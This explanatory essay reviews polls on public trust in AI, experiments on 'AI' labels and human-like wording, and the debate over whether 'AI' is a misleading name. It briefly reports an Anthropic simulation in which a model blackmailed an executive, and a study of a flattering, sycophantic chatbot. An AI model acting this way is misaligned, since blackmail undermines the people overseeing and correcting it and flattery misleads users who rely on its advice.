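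The level of trust also depends on the question. In Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), a survey about who should govern AI, 50% of respondents trusted "tech companies", more than three times the Public Record's share for "AI companies", so neither figure measures trust in the industry as a whole. Both surveys, however, found more trust in independent experts than in companies.

Trusting a company is different from trusting what its chatbot writes. Quinnipiac found that 21% of Americans thought they could trust information generated by AI most or almost all of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever, yet 51% had used AI to research something. People can sensibly use a source they only half trust if they check it or if little depends on the answer, so these findings don't necessarily conflict, though Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, calls them a striking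 contradiction. A poll about trust doesn't measure whether people check the answers.

### Is it "AI" they dislike, or chatbots?

If people's attitudes to "AI" were attitudes to chatbots, they would answer questions about the two similarly. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It asked the same 2,519 adults about AI and then about generative AI. It described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations, and generative AI as a type of AI that creates new content.

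Nearly half (48.6%) put AI in the top two categories of risk to society, and 40.3% did so for generative AI. These figures are hard to compare because the top two answers were "mostly" and "very" risky for AI, but "very" and "extremely" risky for generative AI. The bottom two labels were the same for both, so comparing those answers is fairer. There, 14% thought AI posed little or no risk to society, compared with 21% for generative AI. But 25% saw little or no benefit in AI, compared with 34% for generative AI. People seem to think generative AI matters less than AI, in both its risks and its benefits.

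In Pew's February survey, 61% of chatbot users said the tools helped their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and to expect AI to harm society (48%), so their worry about "AI" must be about more than whether chatbots are useful to them.

People can also give milder answers when a question names a product. When Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, 41% said good and 40% said bad. Five months earlier, "good" led by 20 points.

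### "AI" against its uses

People's opinions of AI depend far more on which use they are asked about than on how a general question about AI is worded. Annenberg asked people what impact AI would have on the United States over ten years, then asked the same about 13 areas. It split the areas between two surveys of mostly the same people.

| Expected impact of AI | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
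| **February–March 2026** | | |
| The US overall | 17% | 42% |
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Government services | 24% | 31% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| The creative arts | 22% | 43% |
| Mental health | 17% | 48% |
| **June–July 2026** | | |
| The US overall | 18% | 39% |
| Education | 29% | 40% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 12% | 51% |
| Jobs | 12% | 58% |
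| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
| Privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

In the earlier survey, negative answers about AI overall led positive ones by 25 points. Among the same people, positive answers about AI in medical research led by 41 points, a difference of about 66 points.

Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas in which people viewed AI positively overall, so naming a specific subject doesn't by itself make people like AI more. Part of the reason is that the list mixes uses of AI, such as medical research, with consequences people fear, such as loss of privacy.

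Wording also matters in questions about competition with other countries. When Annenberg asked about "U.S. competition with China", only 5% expected AI to have a positive impact, and 30% weren't sure. In a Fox News poll of voters, competitiveness with other countries was the only subject on which more people thought AI helped (38%) than hurt (32%). Some of Annenberg's respondents may have taken a positive impact on competition to mean a friendlier relationship.

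Quinnipiac's results are closer to ordinary medicine. In its poll, 45% said AI would do more harm than good in health care and 43% said more good than harm, compared with 55% to 34% for daily life and 64% to 27% for education. The poll also asked whom people would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone and 14% a human alone, while 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, another computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a lack of trust in AI. But 84% would rely on AI at least partly, and wanting a person to check even an accurate tool is reasonable, since the two may make different mistakes.

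Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that Americans were more open to AI assisting with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them alone. Some uses are unpopular even when little is at stake. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 49% of respondents viewed businesses' use of AI to create advertisements negatively and 19% positively.

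### Which countries are more favourable?

In June 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, a larger share than in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

*The 2026 AI Index Report*, an annual collection of data from the research institute Stanford HAI, brings together surveys from more than 30 countries. Indonesia and China stood out for their optimism about AI in 2025. India and Nigeria ranked highest both for trust in AI and for the share of workers who deliberately used it at work, while Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia were low on both.

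People in Japan were among the least likely to agree with statements about AI. Those statements expressed nervousness as well as trust and excitement, so low agreement may reflect indifference, or a general reluctance to agree with pollsters, more than dislike of AI.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* concludes that distrust is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. In Africa, South America and Asia, trust in AI brands exceeded distrust by about 50 points on average. Stanford's results for Germany and its neighbours don't fit that conclusion very well, although they measure trust in AI at work rather than trust in brands. International polls are also often conducted online, and in countries such as India and Nigeria, online polls tend to reach people who are richer and more urban than average, so the real gap between countries may be smaller than it looks.

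### What did the promotion achieve?

Americans' use of AI has risen but their trust in it has not, which suggests that marketing does not simply persuade people. AI companies advertised far more in 2025 than in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in Gallup's surveys. In Quinnipiac's, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, partly because fewer people had no opinion. Yet Navigator Research found that 56% of Americans used AI weekly by October 2026, up seven points since December. Even among people with an unfavourable view of AI, 35% used it.

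The advertising probably didn't create the distrust either. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, before the big advertising budgets, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Concern kept growing only among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

The ads may still have worked. Opinion might have been worse without them, and a company can profit from a customer who uses its chatbot without trusting it. Google, the biggest spender on television in 2025, may even have gained some trust. Morning Consult found that its Gemini was the only leading AI brand to make a notable gain in American trust, while seven of the ten lost trust. But Gemini also improved as a product and appears in services that people already use. A survey by Just Capital (2026) also found the public more positive about AI's effects on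 productivity and job satisfaction in the summer than in the spring.

Some promotion may have backfired, because a company that tells employers they will never need to hire again is also telling workers that their jobs are at risk. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The polls don't cover where people got that idea, so they can't show how much of it came from the industry.

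### Concern isn't the same as misunderstanding

A worry rests on a misunderstanding if learning how the system works would make it go away. For example, someone might avoid ChatGPT because they think an employee types every reply. But a person who knows how an LLM works can still fear that their employer will replace them with one, so that fear doesn't have to rest on a misunderstanding.

Surveys give little reason to think that most concern about AI is mistaken. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives (40% compared with 22%). People rated their own knowledge, and some will have overrated it, but feeling well informed doesn't remove the worry. Pew similarly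 found that 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to harm society, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little.

Doubts about AI's accuracy are often well founded, rather than the result of misunderstanding the technology. Eom and colleagues found that 74% of Americans agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53% said they had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real.

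AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In figures that Stanford HAI cites, 84% of experts expected AI to benefit medical care, compared with 44% of US adults, and 61% expected it to benefit schools, compared with 24%. Experts may well know more about what AI will be able to do, but many, like Anthropic's staff, have a stake in its success. The disagreement about schools may be mainly about what children should learn to do without AI, which technical knowledge doesn't settle.

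In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% were somewhat or very concerned about the most extreme risk, that future AI could threaten human survival. The heads of the leading AI companies have publicly warned of the same danger, so people who share this concern haven't misunderstood what the industry has told them, even if they turn out to be wrong.

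## Do labels and human-like wording change what people think?

Labels and human-like wording can change what people think, but the effects depend on what researchers measure, and many are small. People expect a device to work better when they hear that it uses AI, even if it contains none. The "AI" label can also lower trust, and in one set of experiments it made people less willing to buy products. Human-like wording, such as saying that a model "thinks", seems to have little effect on opinions or trust when people read it once.

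The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers decided at random who saw which words. They typically took less than an hour.

### A model that "thinks"

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of human-like wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analysed responses from 815 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They left out anyone who had studied computer science or taken an AI course, and anyone who did badly on a reading test about the texts.

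Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Two groups read about LLMs and two about recommendation systems. For each technology, one group's articles used human-like wording and the other's gave the same facts in plain wording.

To produce the plain versions, the researchers replaced human-like verbs, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also rewrote sentences so that people use the system to do something, instead of the system doing it by itself. In one article, they changed a statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" to one that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like and plain versions both used the term "AI", so the experiment didn't test the label itself.

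A fifth group of 97 people read warnings about AI, including a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and a report by Anthropic on simulations in which its model blackmailed an executive. The researchers added this group to check whether one reading session could change people's views at all.

Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations fit the same data. If the data are eight times as probable when wording has no effect as when it has one, the Bayes factor is 8 in favour of no effect. A factor of 1 favours neither explanation. They treated factors below 3 as inconclusive, those from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and those above 10 as strong. Unlike an ordinary significance test, which can only fail to find an effect, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is none.

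The table lists the factors for six of the 13 measures. The first column of figures combines both technologies. In the last column, a factor below 1 means the data fit "no change" better.

| What people judged | Support for no effect of human-like wording | Support for a change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | 8.2 | 147,324 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | 8.0 | 36.9 |
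| How responsible AI itself is for harm | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Whether people could lose control of AI | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Whether AI will match human doctors in 10–20 years | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Whether AI will match human teachers in 10–20 years | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Twelve of the 13 measures gave moderate evidence that human-like wording made no difference. The other, a question about teachers, was inconclusive, though answers from people who read about LLMs leaned slightly towards an effect, with a factor of 1.6. The teacher question is one of the few in the study about what AI will be able to do, so it would be worth asking again in a larger sample.

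The very large factor for the warnings measures how strong the evidence is that views of AI's effect on society changed, not how much they changed. In the group given the warnings, the average answer moved 0.4 points towards the negative end of a five-point scale. In the other four groups it moved slightly the other way, so answering the same question twice can't explain the shift.

The researchers also checked whether people picked up human-like wording. Participants described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot before and after reading, and an LLM counted the human-like phrases. For the articles about LLMs, there was strong evidence (a factor of 18) that the two versions didn't differ in effect. People who read the warnings used more human-like phrases afterwards, but the evidence for this is inconclusive by the researchers' own standard (a factor of 2.7), though Hou and colleagues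 call it strong.

### How much does that result rule out?

The evidence for "no effect" depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. They assumed that a real effect would typically be about half a point on a five-point scale, which is larger than the effect the warnings had. When they repeated the separate analyses for each technology with half that size, only five of the 17 results that had favoured no effect still reached a factor of 3. The experiment therefore makes large immediate effects unlikely, but it could easily have missed small ones.

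The participants weren't typical of the country either. About 61% were under 40, and 89% had used a chatbot. People who have used a product may pay less attention to the verbs in an article about it.

The articles also weren't advertisements. Hou and colleagues chose explainers they considered neutral, although they adapted several from pages by OpenAI, the internet company Cloudflare and the chip maker Nvidia. Both versions made the same claims about what the technology could do. In a real advertisement, those claims may well matter more than whether a model "answers" or "outputs an answer". The average view of AI's effect on society became slightly more positive in all four groups that read the explainers. What the articles said could have caused this, but no group read about something else, so we can't be sure.

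### Human-like wording and trust

Critics often warn that human-like descriptions lead people to trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people and 16 imaginary products, arranged in pairs of the same kind, such as two shopping assistants or two drones. For each pair, participants read a short human-like pitch for one product and a short plain one for the other, then chose the product they would be more likely to trust.

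Participants chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the one with the plain description 2,441 times (49%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team had no obvious reason to want this result, since one of the researchers, Emily Bender, is a prominent critic of the term "AI".

Preferences varied somewhat by type of product. People preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants in both rounds of the study, even though the second round used a different kind of human-like language. They also preferred a human-like description of one legal adviser, JurisDecide, but a plain description of its competitor, Judy. Among age groups, only people aged 61 to 65 clearly preferred human-like descriptions. With so many comparisons, some of these results are probably due to chance, though the one for assistants is more convincing because it appeared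 twice.

Participants had to pick one product from each pair, and some explained that they were choosing the lesser of two evils, so the study shows which description people preferred but not how much they trusted either product. Participants also couldn't try the products, so the study doesn't show how wording affects people who are using a system and deciding whether to believe it.

### Presenting a model as a companion

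A stronger message has a clearer effect. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented LLMs as machines, one as tools and one as companions, but the information was otherwise the same. In November 2024, 470 Americans without specialist knowledge watched one of the videos or none, then rated how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

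People who had watched the companion video rated LLMs' capacities at 2.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.4 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.0 against 4.5) and emotional ones (2.2 against 1.6), but not for bodily ones. The effect remained when the researchers removed the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what it had told them. They still mostly denied that LLMs have emotions. A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, found the same effect.

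These results don't contradict those of Hou and colleagues, who tried to change only the wording and keep the claims the same. The companion video made a claim about what an LLM is, telling people it could be a social partner. This makes it closer to advertising than Hou and colleagues' experiment, since Microsoft has marketed Copilot as a "companion". The two studies also measured different things, as Hou and colleagues asked mostly about AI's consequences, while Chen and colleagues asked about its mind.

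Believing that an LLM has more of a mind didn't make people trust it more. People who watched the companion video rated their trust in the LLM's answers at 4.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for those who watched the tool video. A company that wants people to rely on its chatbot at work might therefore do better to call it a tool.

In the second experiment, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary LLM called Theta. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video did make people less likely to agree with Theta when its answer contradicted itself. They agreed with such answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole.

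A little experience with the chatbot Theta also weakened the effect of the companion message. Viewers who had already worked with Theta rated the cognitive capacities of LLMs at 5.4, compared with 5.8 for those who hadn't. But half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, so experience with a better chatbot might not have lowered the ratings.

### Does "AI" sound more capable?

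The term "AI" sounds more capable than some alternatives, but not all. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave 397 people one of ten terms for a system and asked what they associated with it. In a second experiment, 622 people read about a workplace decision made by a human manager or by a system with one of six names. The system either evaluated an employee from recorded customer calls or assigned an employee to check a machine. The table shows average ratings for four of the terms.

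| Term | Competence (1–5) | Human-likeness (1–5) | Trust to evaluate staff (1–7) | Trust to assign work (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Algorithm | 3.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Computer program | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Human manager | Not asked | Not asked | 4.6 | 5.4 |

People thought "artificial intelligence" sounded more competent than "algorithm" and much more competent than "sophisticated statistical model". But "computer program" sounded just as competent, perhaps because people have seen computer programs work. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more human-like than any of the other three terms. Participants also compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, and the term made no significant difference to these comparisons.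 Langer and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison with humans may lead people to think of every system as "not a human".

Langer and colleagues ran these experiments before ChatGPT, mostly with British participants. "AI" may now bring a particular chatbot to mind, which could change how competent or familiar the term sounds. Anyone proposing to replace the word would need newer results and would have to consider the substitute's own associations.

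### Expecting help from AI that isn't there

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that can still make patients feel better because they expect it to. Researchers have used the same idea to test what people expect from AI. They tell participants that an AI system is helping them with a task when no AI is involved.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another to solve word puzzles. Those who believed an AI was adapting the puzzles to them expected to do better. They still held this more favourable view after finishing, although the puzzles were equally difficult for everyone.

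If people in a product test rate an "AI" feature more highly than the old version, part of the difference may come from their expectations. A fairer test would also give some people the old version and tell them it had AI.

The newest of these experiments used a computer mouse, a product some companies market as "AI-assisted". In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with the same ordinary office mouse under three descriptions. They told the students that it was a plain mouse, that it used machine learning to correct jerky movements, or that it adapted to the user's heart rate and sweat. For the third description, students rested their other hand on a fake sensor.

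Before each round, the students predicted how well they would do compared with the other versions, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each "AI" version. They actually performed about the same with all three, missing 9.0% of targets with the plain mouse and 8.2% and 9.0% with the "AI" versions. Their combined scores for speed and accuracy were almost identical. They also didn't rate the task as significantly easier with the "AI" versions, or those versions as more usable. Yet in interviews some described the version with supposed machine learning as "smoother" or "faster", and none suspected a trick.

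The label alone didn't cause the higher expectations, because the researchers also told students what the AI would do. Someone who hears that a mouse corrects jerky movements has good reason to expect fewer mistakes, whatever the feature is called. Describing the same correction to another group without mentioning AI would separate the effect of the label from that of the description. The sample was also small and consisted almost entirely of students in technical subjects, so the experiment could have missed small effects on performance.

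People's expectations of AI can be hard to lower. *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested 66 people on recognising letters flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers told one group that an AI system would improve their performance and reduce stress, and the other that it was unreliable and risky and had made earlier users perform worse. Neither group had any AI, but both expected to do better with the supposed system switched on. In an online repeat with 95 people, the negative description again didn't lower expectations.

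Participants in the first experiment also did somewhat better when they thought the AI was active. The researchers used a statistical model of decision-making to trace this to people taking in information faster. The students with the computer mouse did not improve, so any effect on real performance probably depends on the task.

### Does the label raise or lower trust?

People can expect AI to perform well without trusting it. In the experiment by Langer and colleagues, people trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm" or a "statistical model" to evaluate staff, although it had sounded more competent. The task affected trust more than the name did. Trust in AI roughly doubled when the AI was assigning maintenance work instead of evaluating an employee.

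Labels on text can lower trust too. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), researchers showed an article to a random sample of UK adults and told half of them that AI had generated it. Those people considered it less accurate, but the label had few wider effects. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether such labels matter. The random sample is valuable because most of those experiments used volunteers.

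*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) sometimes mislabeled the source of health information to separate the label's effect from the source's. Participants trusted the information most when an LLM had written it but the label named a human, and least when a human had written it but the label named AI. They seem to have preferred the LLM's writing but trusted information less when it was labeled as AI-written. The label's effect was modest, about 0.15 of a point.

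A label may have no effect if people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. A plain "AI" label did not significantly change what they thought of it, presumably because most could already tell it was AI. Warnings about its flattery or the effects of that flattery lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), but had little effect on whether its advice swayed people.

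### Does the label sell products?

The best-known experiments suggest that including the words "artificial intelligence" in a product's description can make people less willing to buy it. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu ran six, summarised in Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024). In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the words "artificial intelligence". The group that read those words was less willing to buy the television. The researchers found the same pattern across a range of products and services, and traced it to lower "emotional trust".

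Washington State University reports that Cicek advised companies to describe what a product does and avoid AI buzzwords, especially for products that customers consider risky. Dell's head of product expressed similar doubts about the term "AI" in 2026.

These experiments isolate the label's effect better than the computer mouse experiment did, because the rest of the description stayed the same. But they measured only what people said they would buy. An online shop could run a stronger test by showing the words "artificial intelligence" to a random half of its visitors and counting sales. The results would probably vary by product. The term may put people off a television but attract them to translation software, where AI is the reason to buy it.

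An AI label can both raise people's expectations of a product and make them less willing to buy it. Someone may believe that a television with AI would recommend better films and still not want it, because they worry about privacy or about paying for something they don't need. Researchers have mostly studied the two effects with different products and different people, so it would help to ask the same people about both.

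### How could researchers test years of marketing?

The students with the computer mouse and the people who expected to benefit from a supposedly harmful AI arrived with their expectations. These could have come from advertising, but also from news, films or good experiences with AI. An hour-long experiment can't show which, because people have formed most of their ideas before it begins.

Researchers could test whether labels and human-like wording change what people think by using a browser extension to alter what volunteers read over two or three years. The extension could replace "AI" with a plain description of each product for one randomly chosen group, remove human-like wording for another and leave everything unchanged for a third. Every few months, researchers would ask all three groups what they think AI can do, how much they trust it and what they have bought. They could then compare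 the answers about what AI can do with tests of the systems available at the time.

By the usual formula, such a study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Researchers would have to recruit more than that, because many people drop out of long studies. Hou and colleagues had about 360 in each of their combined groups. The extension couldn't change television ads or conversations with friends, so the result would probably understate the effect of the wording.

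Companies could run a better test of advertising itself by choosing cities at random, reducing or rewording their AI advertising there for several years, and letting independent researchers survey people in those cities and elsewhere. National news would reach both groups, so any lasting difference would probably come from the ads. The number of cities would matter as much as the number of people surveyed, since everyone in a city would see similar advertising. Companies would have to agree in advance to publish the results, even if they showed that the ads had misled people or wasted money.

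Researchers should also record how much people use chatbots, but they shouldn't compare only people who use them equally often. If advertising persuades someone to try a chatbot, and using it then changes what they think AI is, that change is partly an effect of the advertising.

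## Is "AI" a misleading name?

"AI" works well enough as the name of a research field, but customers learn very little about a product from it. Critics also argue that the name makes unrelated programs look like one clever machine. That complaint is fair for much of the software that companies sell as AI, but weaker for LLMs, because a single model now does jobs that used to need separate programs. Most replacements critics propose are as vague as "AI" or harder to understand, though "LLM chatbot" is a clear improvement where it fits.

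### The case against the name

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write, "To put it bluntly, 'AI' is a marketing term". In their view, sellers use the term when they will profit from making people believe that a product resembles a human and can do things that need human judgement, perception or creativity.

Bender and Hanna also argue that the term doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. They would rather talk about "automation" and ask what a product automates. They find five kinds of job:

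- making decisions about people, such as who gets a loan
- classifying things, such as photographs
- recommending films or products
- transcribing or translating
- generating text and images

They think that using one name for all this creates an illusion of intelligence. If people think the sharpening tool in their photo software is the same thing as a system that answers any question, both seem more intelligent than either would alone. People may then accept automation elsewhere, such as in deciding who gets social benefits.

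People make sense of language by working out what its author meant, so they tend to imagine a mind behind any fluent text, including a chatbot's. In a 2026 encyclopedia article, Bender calls this a parlour trick and argues that the shared label "AI" lets salespeople use the same impression to sell products that have nothing to do with conversation. The label can also lead people to credit chatbots with what other AI systems have achieved. Karpf, a scholar of political communication, gives the example of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who won a share of a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI research. Someone who thinks of AI as one thing might conclude from the prize that ChatGPT will soon solve physics.

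In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask readers to imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other trucks. When engineers make a breakthrough in rockets, customers call their vehicle dealer to ask when the faster models will arrive. Fraud is common because buyers don't know what to believe.

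### The case for keeping it

The software developer Simon Willison made the best-known defence of the term in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He pointed out that academics had used the term since the Dartmouth workshop. In his view, the workshop's aims, such as getting machines to use language, fitted LLMs well.

He also had a practical reason. He had been writing "LLM" for a year to avoid suggesting a science-fiction robot, but he had to explain the term at the start of every article. It was also becoming less accurate as language models began to handle images. He decided to write "AI" and trust his readers.

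Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, Willison apologised for having dismissed people who object to the name. He accepted that there were many good arguments against it and that using it was a personal decision. He still chose to use it, preferring to spend his time explaining what the systems can do instead of persuading people to call them something else.

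Willison was right that readers know the word "AI", but they don't all take it to mean the same thing. Many Americans think first of chatbots, and some think of robots and science fiction. One of Willison's readers commented that the term means one thing to researchers and another to people who only know ChatGPT. A writer who uses "AI" without saying more can therefore give many readers the wrong idea, even though they all recognize the word.

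In January 2024, Willison suggested dealing with the science-fiction associations by telling people that ChatGPT "isn't AGI", which he thought nobody could dispute. This advice no longer works well, because AGI has no agreed definition and models have become much more capable. Readers would also have to understand one vague term by comparing it with another.

### Does it matter that the name began as a sales pitch?

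Bender traces the marketing back to 1955, when the Dartmouth organisers needed one name for several problems they wanted a funder to pay for. But a name chosen as advertising can still refer to something. According to the Icelandic sagas, Erik the Red chose the name Greenland to attract settlers, and people know which island it refers to even though ice covers most of it.

The term "AI" can refer to something without describing it well. Bender accepts that it names a research field, with its own journals and with conferences that go back to 1969. A field can cover many technologies under one name, as medicine does. But buyers learn little about software from the label "AI-powered", just as they would learn little about a pill advertised as "medicine-powered".

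Bender and Hanna report that firms selling machine translation, speech synthesis and robotics didn't call their products AI while the field was out of fashion. They began to in the 2010s, when deep learning became practical and investors became interested. If companies adopt and drop the label according to fashion, customers can't learn much about the software from it. American regulators seem to have found the same, since their cases against companies have depended more on specific false claims than on the word "AI".

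Not everyone who uses the label intends to deceive. Willison quotes another programmer, Glyph Lefkowitz, who thinks the term's main purpose has become deceptive but that much of the deception is unintentional. When customers, journalists and competitors all call an industry "AI", a company that insists on "machine learning" makes things harder for itself and gains little.

Some critics exaggerate how much the meaning of "AI" has changed. The philosopher Przegalińska writes in *AI is a marketing trick* that people once reserved the term for systems that might show general intelligence, and now apply it even to spam filters. But reserving it that way was never the rule. In the 1980s, for example, people applied it to expert systems that each did one narrow job.

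Another name might not have prevented the confusion. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2023), agreed with a joke that artificial intelligence was "a poor choice of words in 1954" (the term actually dates from 1955), and thought a different phrase could have prevented much of today's confusion. But the name "expert systems" didn't include the word "intelligence", and companies still bought these systems expecting to replace their experts. "Machine learning" also uses a word for something people do.

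### What the vehicle comparison shows

The word "vehicle" causes little trouble in English because people also have narrower words like "bicycle" and "rocket", which Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary world lacks. Narrower words for AI already exist too, including "chatbot", "spam filter" and "face recognition". The comparison is therefore a better argument for using those words than for giving up "AI".

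Narayanan and Kapoor do roughly this themselves, keeping "AI" in their title but dividing the subject. They call the progress of generative AI genuine and remarkable, though they considered the products immature in 2024. They are much more critical of "predictive AI", software that forecasts what will happen to a person, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The evidence they cite suggests that criminal-risk tools are only slightly more accurate than random guessing. A chatbot's ability to write a good essay is no evidence that such a tool works, but calling both "AI" makes this easier for a judge to overlook.

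It is harder to show that people trust predictive software because chatbots have impressed them. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is from 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. The insurer Allstate wanted to use predictive AI to set prices in Maryland, and the state refused because the result discriminated against older customers. Allstate was interested in the software because it hoped to make more money, not because a chatbot had impressed it.

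Americans don't judge all uses of AI alike, either. In the Annenberg polls, most expected it to help medical research but harm privacy. People who make this distinction may still give one AI product credit for what another has done. The critics support that claim with examples but haven't measured how often it happens.

### One machine or many?

Bender writes that the functions people group under "AI" belong to separate systems, which are "all purpose-built". This is true of AlphaFold and a shop's recommendation system, since neither could do what the other does.

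It was also true of most language software until a few years ago. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains what changed. Developers used to train each model for one task, using examples that people had labelled, so a model that judged whether a review was favourable needed different examples from a translation model. In 2017 researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Earlier language models mostly read one word after another, whereas a Transformer can process a whole document at once during training. This made it practical to train on enormous amounts of unlabelled text, with the single aim of predicting the next token.

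To many researchers' surprise, models trained this way could do a wide range of tasks. The same LLM can now translate a letter, repair a computer program and prove a theorem. In 2025, LLMs reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Many of the most powerful models also work with images and sound. Bender argues that the shared name makes separate systems look like one thing, but each of these models is a single system that does many jobs.

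Bender distinguishes three things researchers mean by "generalization": a system that works on new data, a type of algorithm that developers can train separately for different tasks, and the goal of a machine that learns as flexibly as people do. These don't quite cover LLMs, which can do many tasks without needing a separate version for each one or having to learn like a person.

She would probably reply that an LLM still does only one thing. She describes it as modelling how words are distributed in text and repeatedly producing likely next words, which people then mistake for reasoning. She also argues that good test scores don't establish a general ability unless someone can explain how the system produces them. That is a reasonable warning about tests, but the same system still both translates and writes code. The warning also matters less when someone can check the result directly,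 as with a proof, which can be valid however the model arrived at it.

The critics' argument is stronger for finished products. A company's coding agent and its customer service bot may use the same LLM but have different instructions, tools and safeguards, so someone who has seen the agent write excellent code can't assume that the bot will give the right refund. Specialised models also remain in use, and Keller and Eisenmann report that developers still prefer an older kind of Transformer for machine translation.

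Bender and Hanna's five kinds of automation are useful, although LLMs blur the technical differences between them. One model could screen job applications, sort photographs, recommend a film, translate a letter and write a poem, so the list describes tasks more than technologies. A buyer still needs to know the task, because a mistake in a film recommendation does much less harm than one in a decision about someone's benefits.

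### Can software "understand"?

The other half of the complaint is about the word "intelligence" and the verbs that go with it. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for using what he called wishful mnemonics, names that describe what a programmer hopes part of a program will do. His example was a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anybody could then be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) applies his criticism to today's chatbots.

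This is a good test, and a program could pass it. McDermott wrote that the researcher was begging the question "until proven innocent", which leaves room for evidence. Bender and Inie are stricter, holding that even perfect performance of a task people associate with intelligence wouldn't make a system intelligent.

Przegalińska uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room to make a similar point. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering Chinese messages. The replies make sense to people outside, even though the person writing them doesn't understand them. Przegalińska thinks LLMs are sophisticated versions of this room.

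She then gives a more practical reason to care whether a system understands. A system that really understands medical diagnosis should work reliably for different groups of patients, whereas one that has only learned patterns from one group will fail on others. This standard is separate from Searle's. Reliability comes in degrees, so a hospital can use it to choose between two systems. Searle's argument can't help with that choice because it applies to any program that follows rules, however well it performs.

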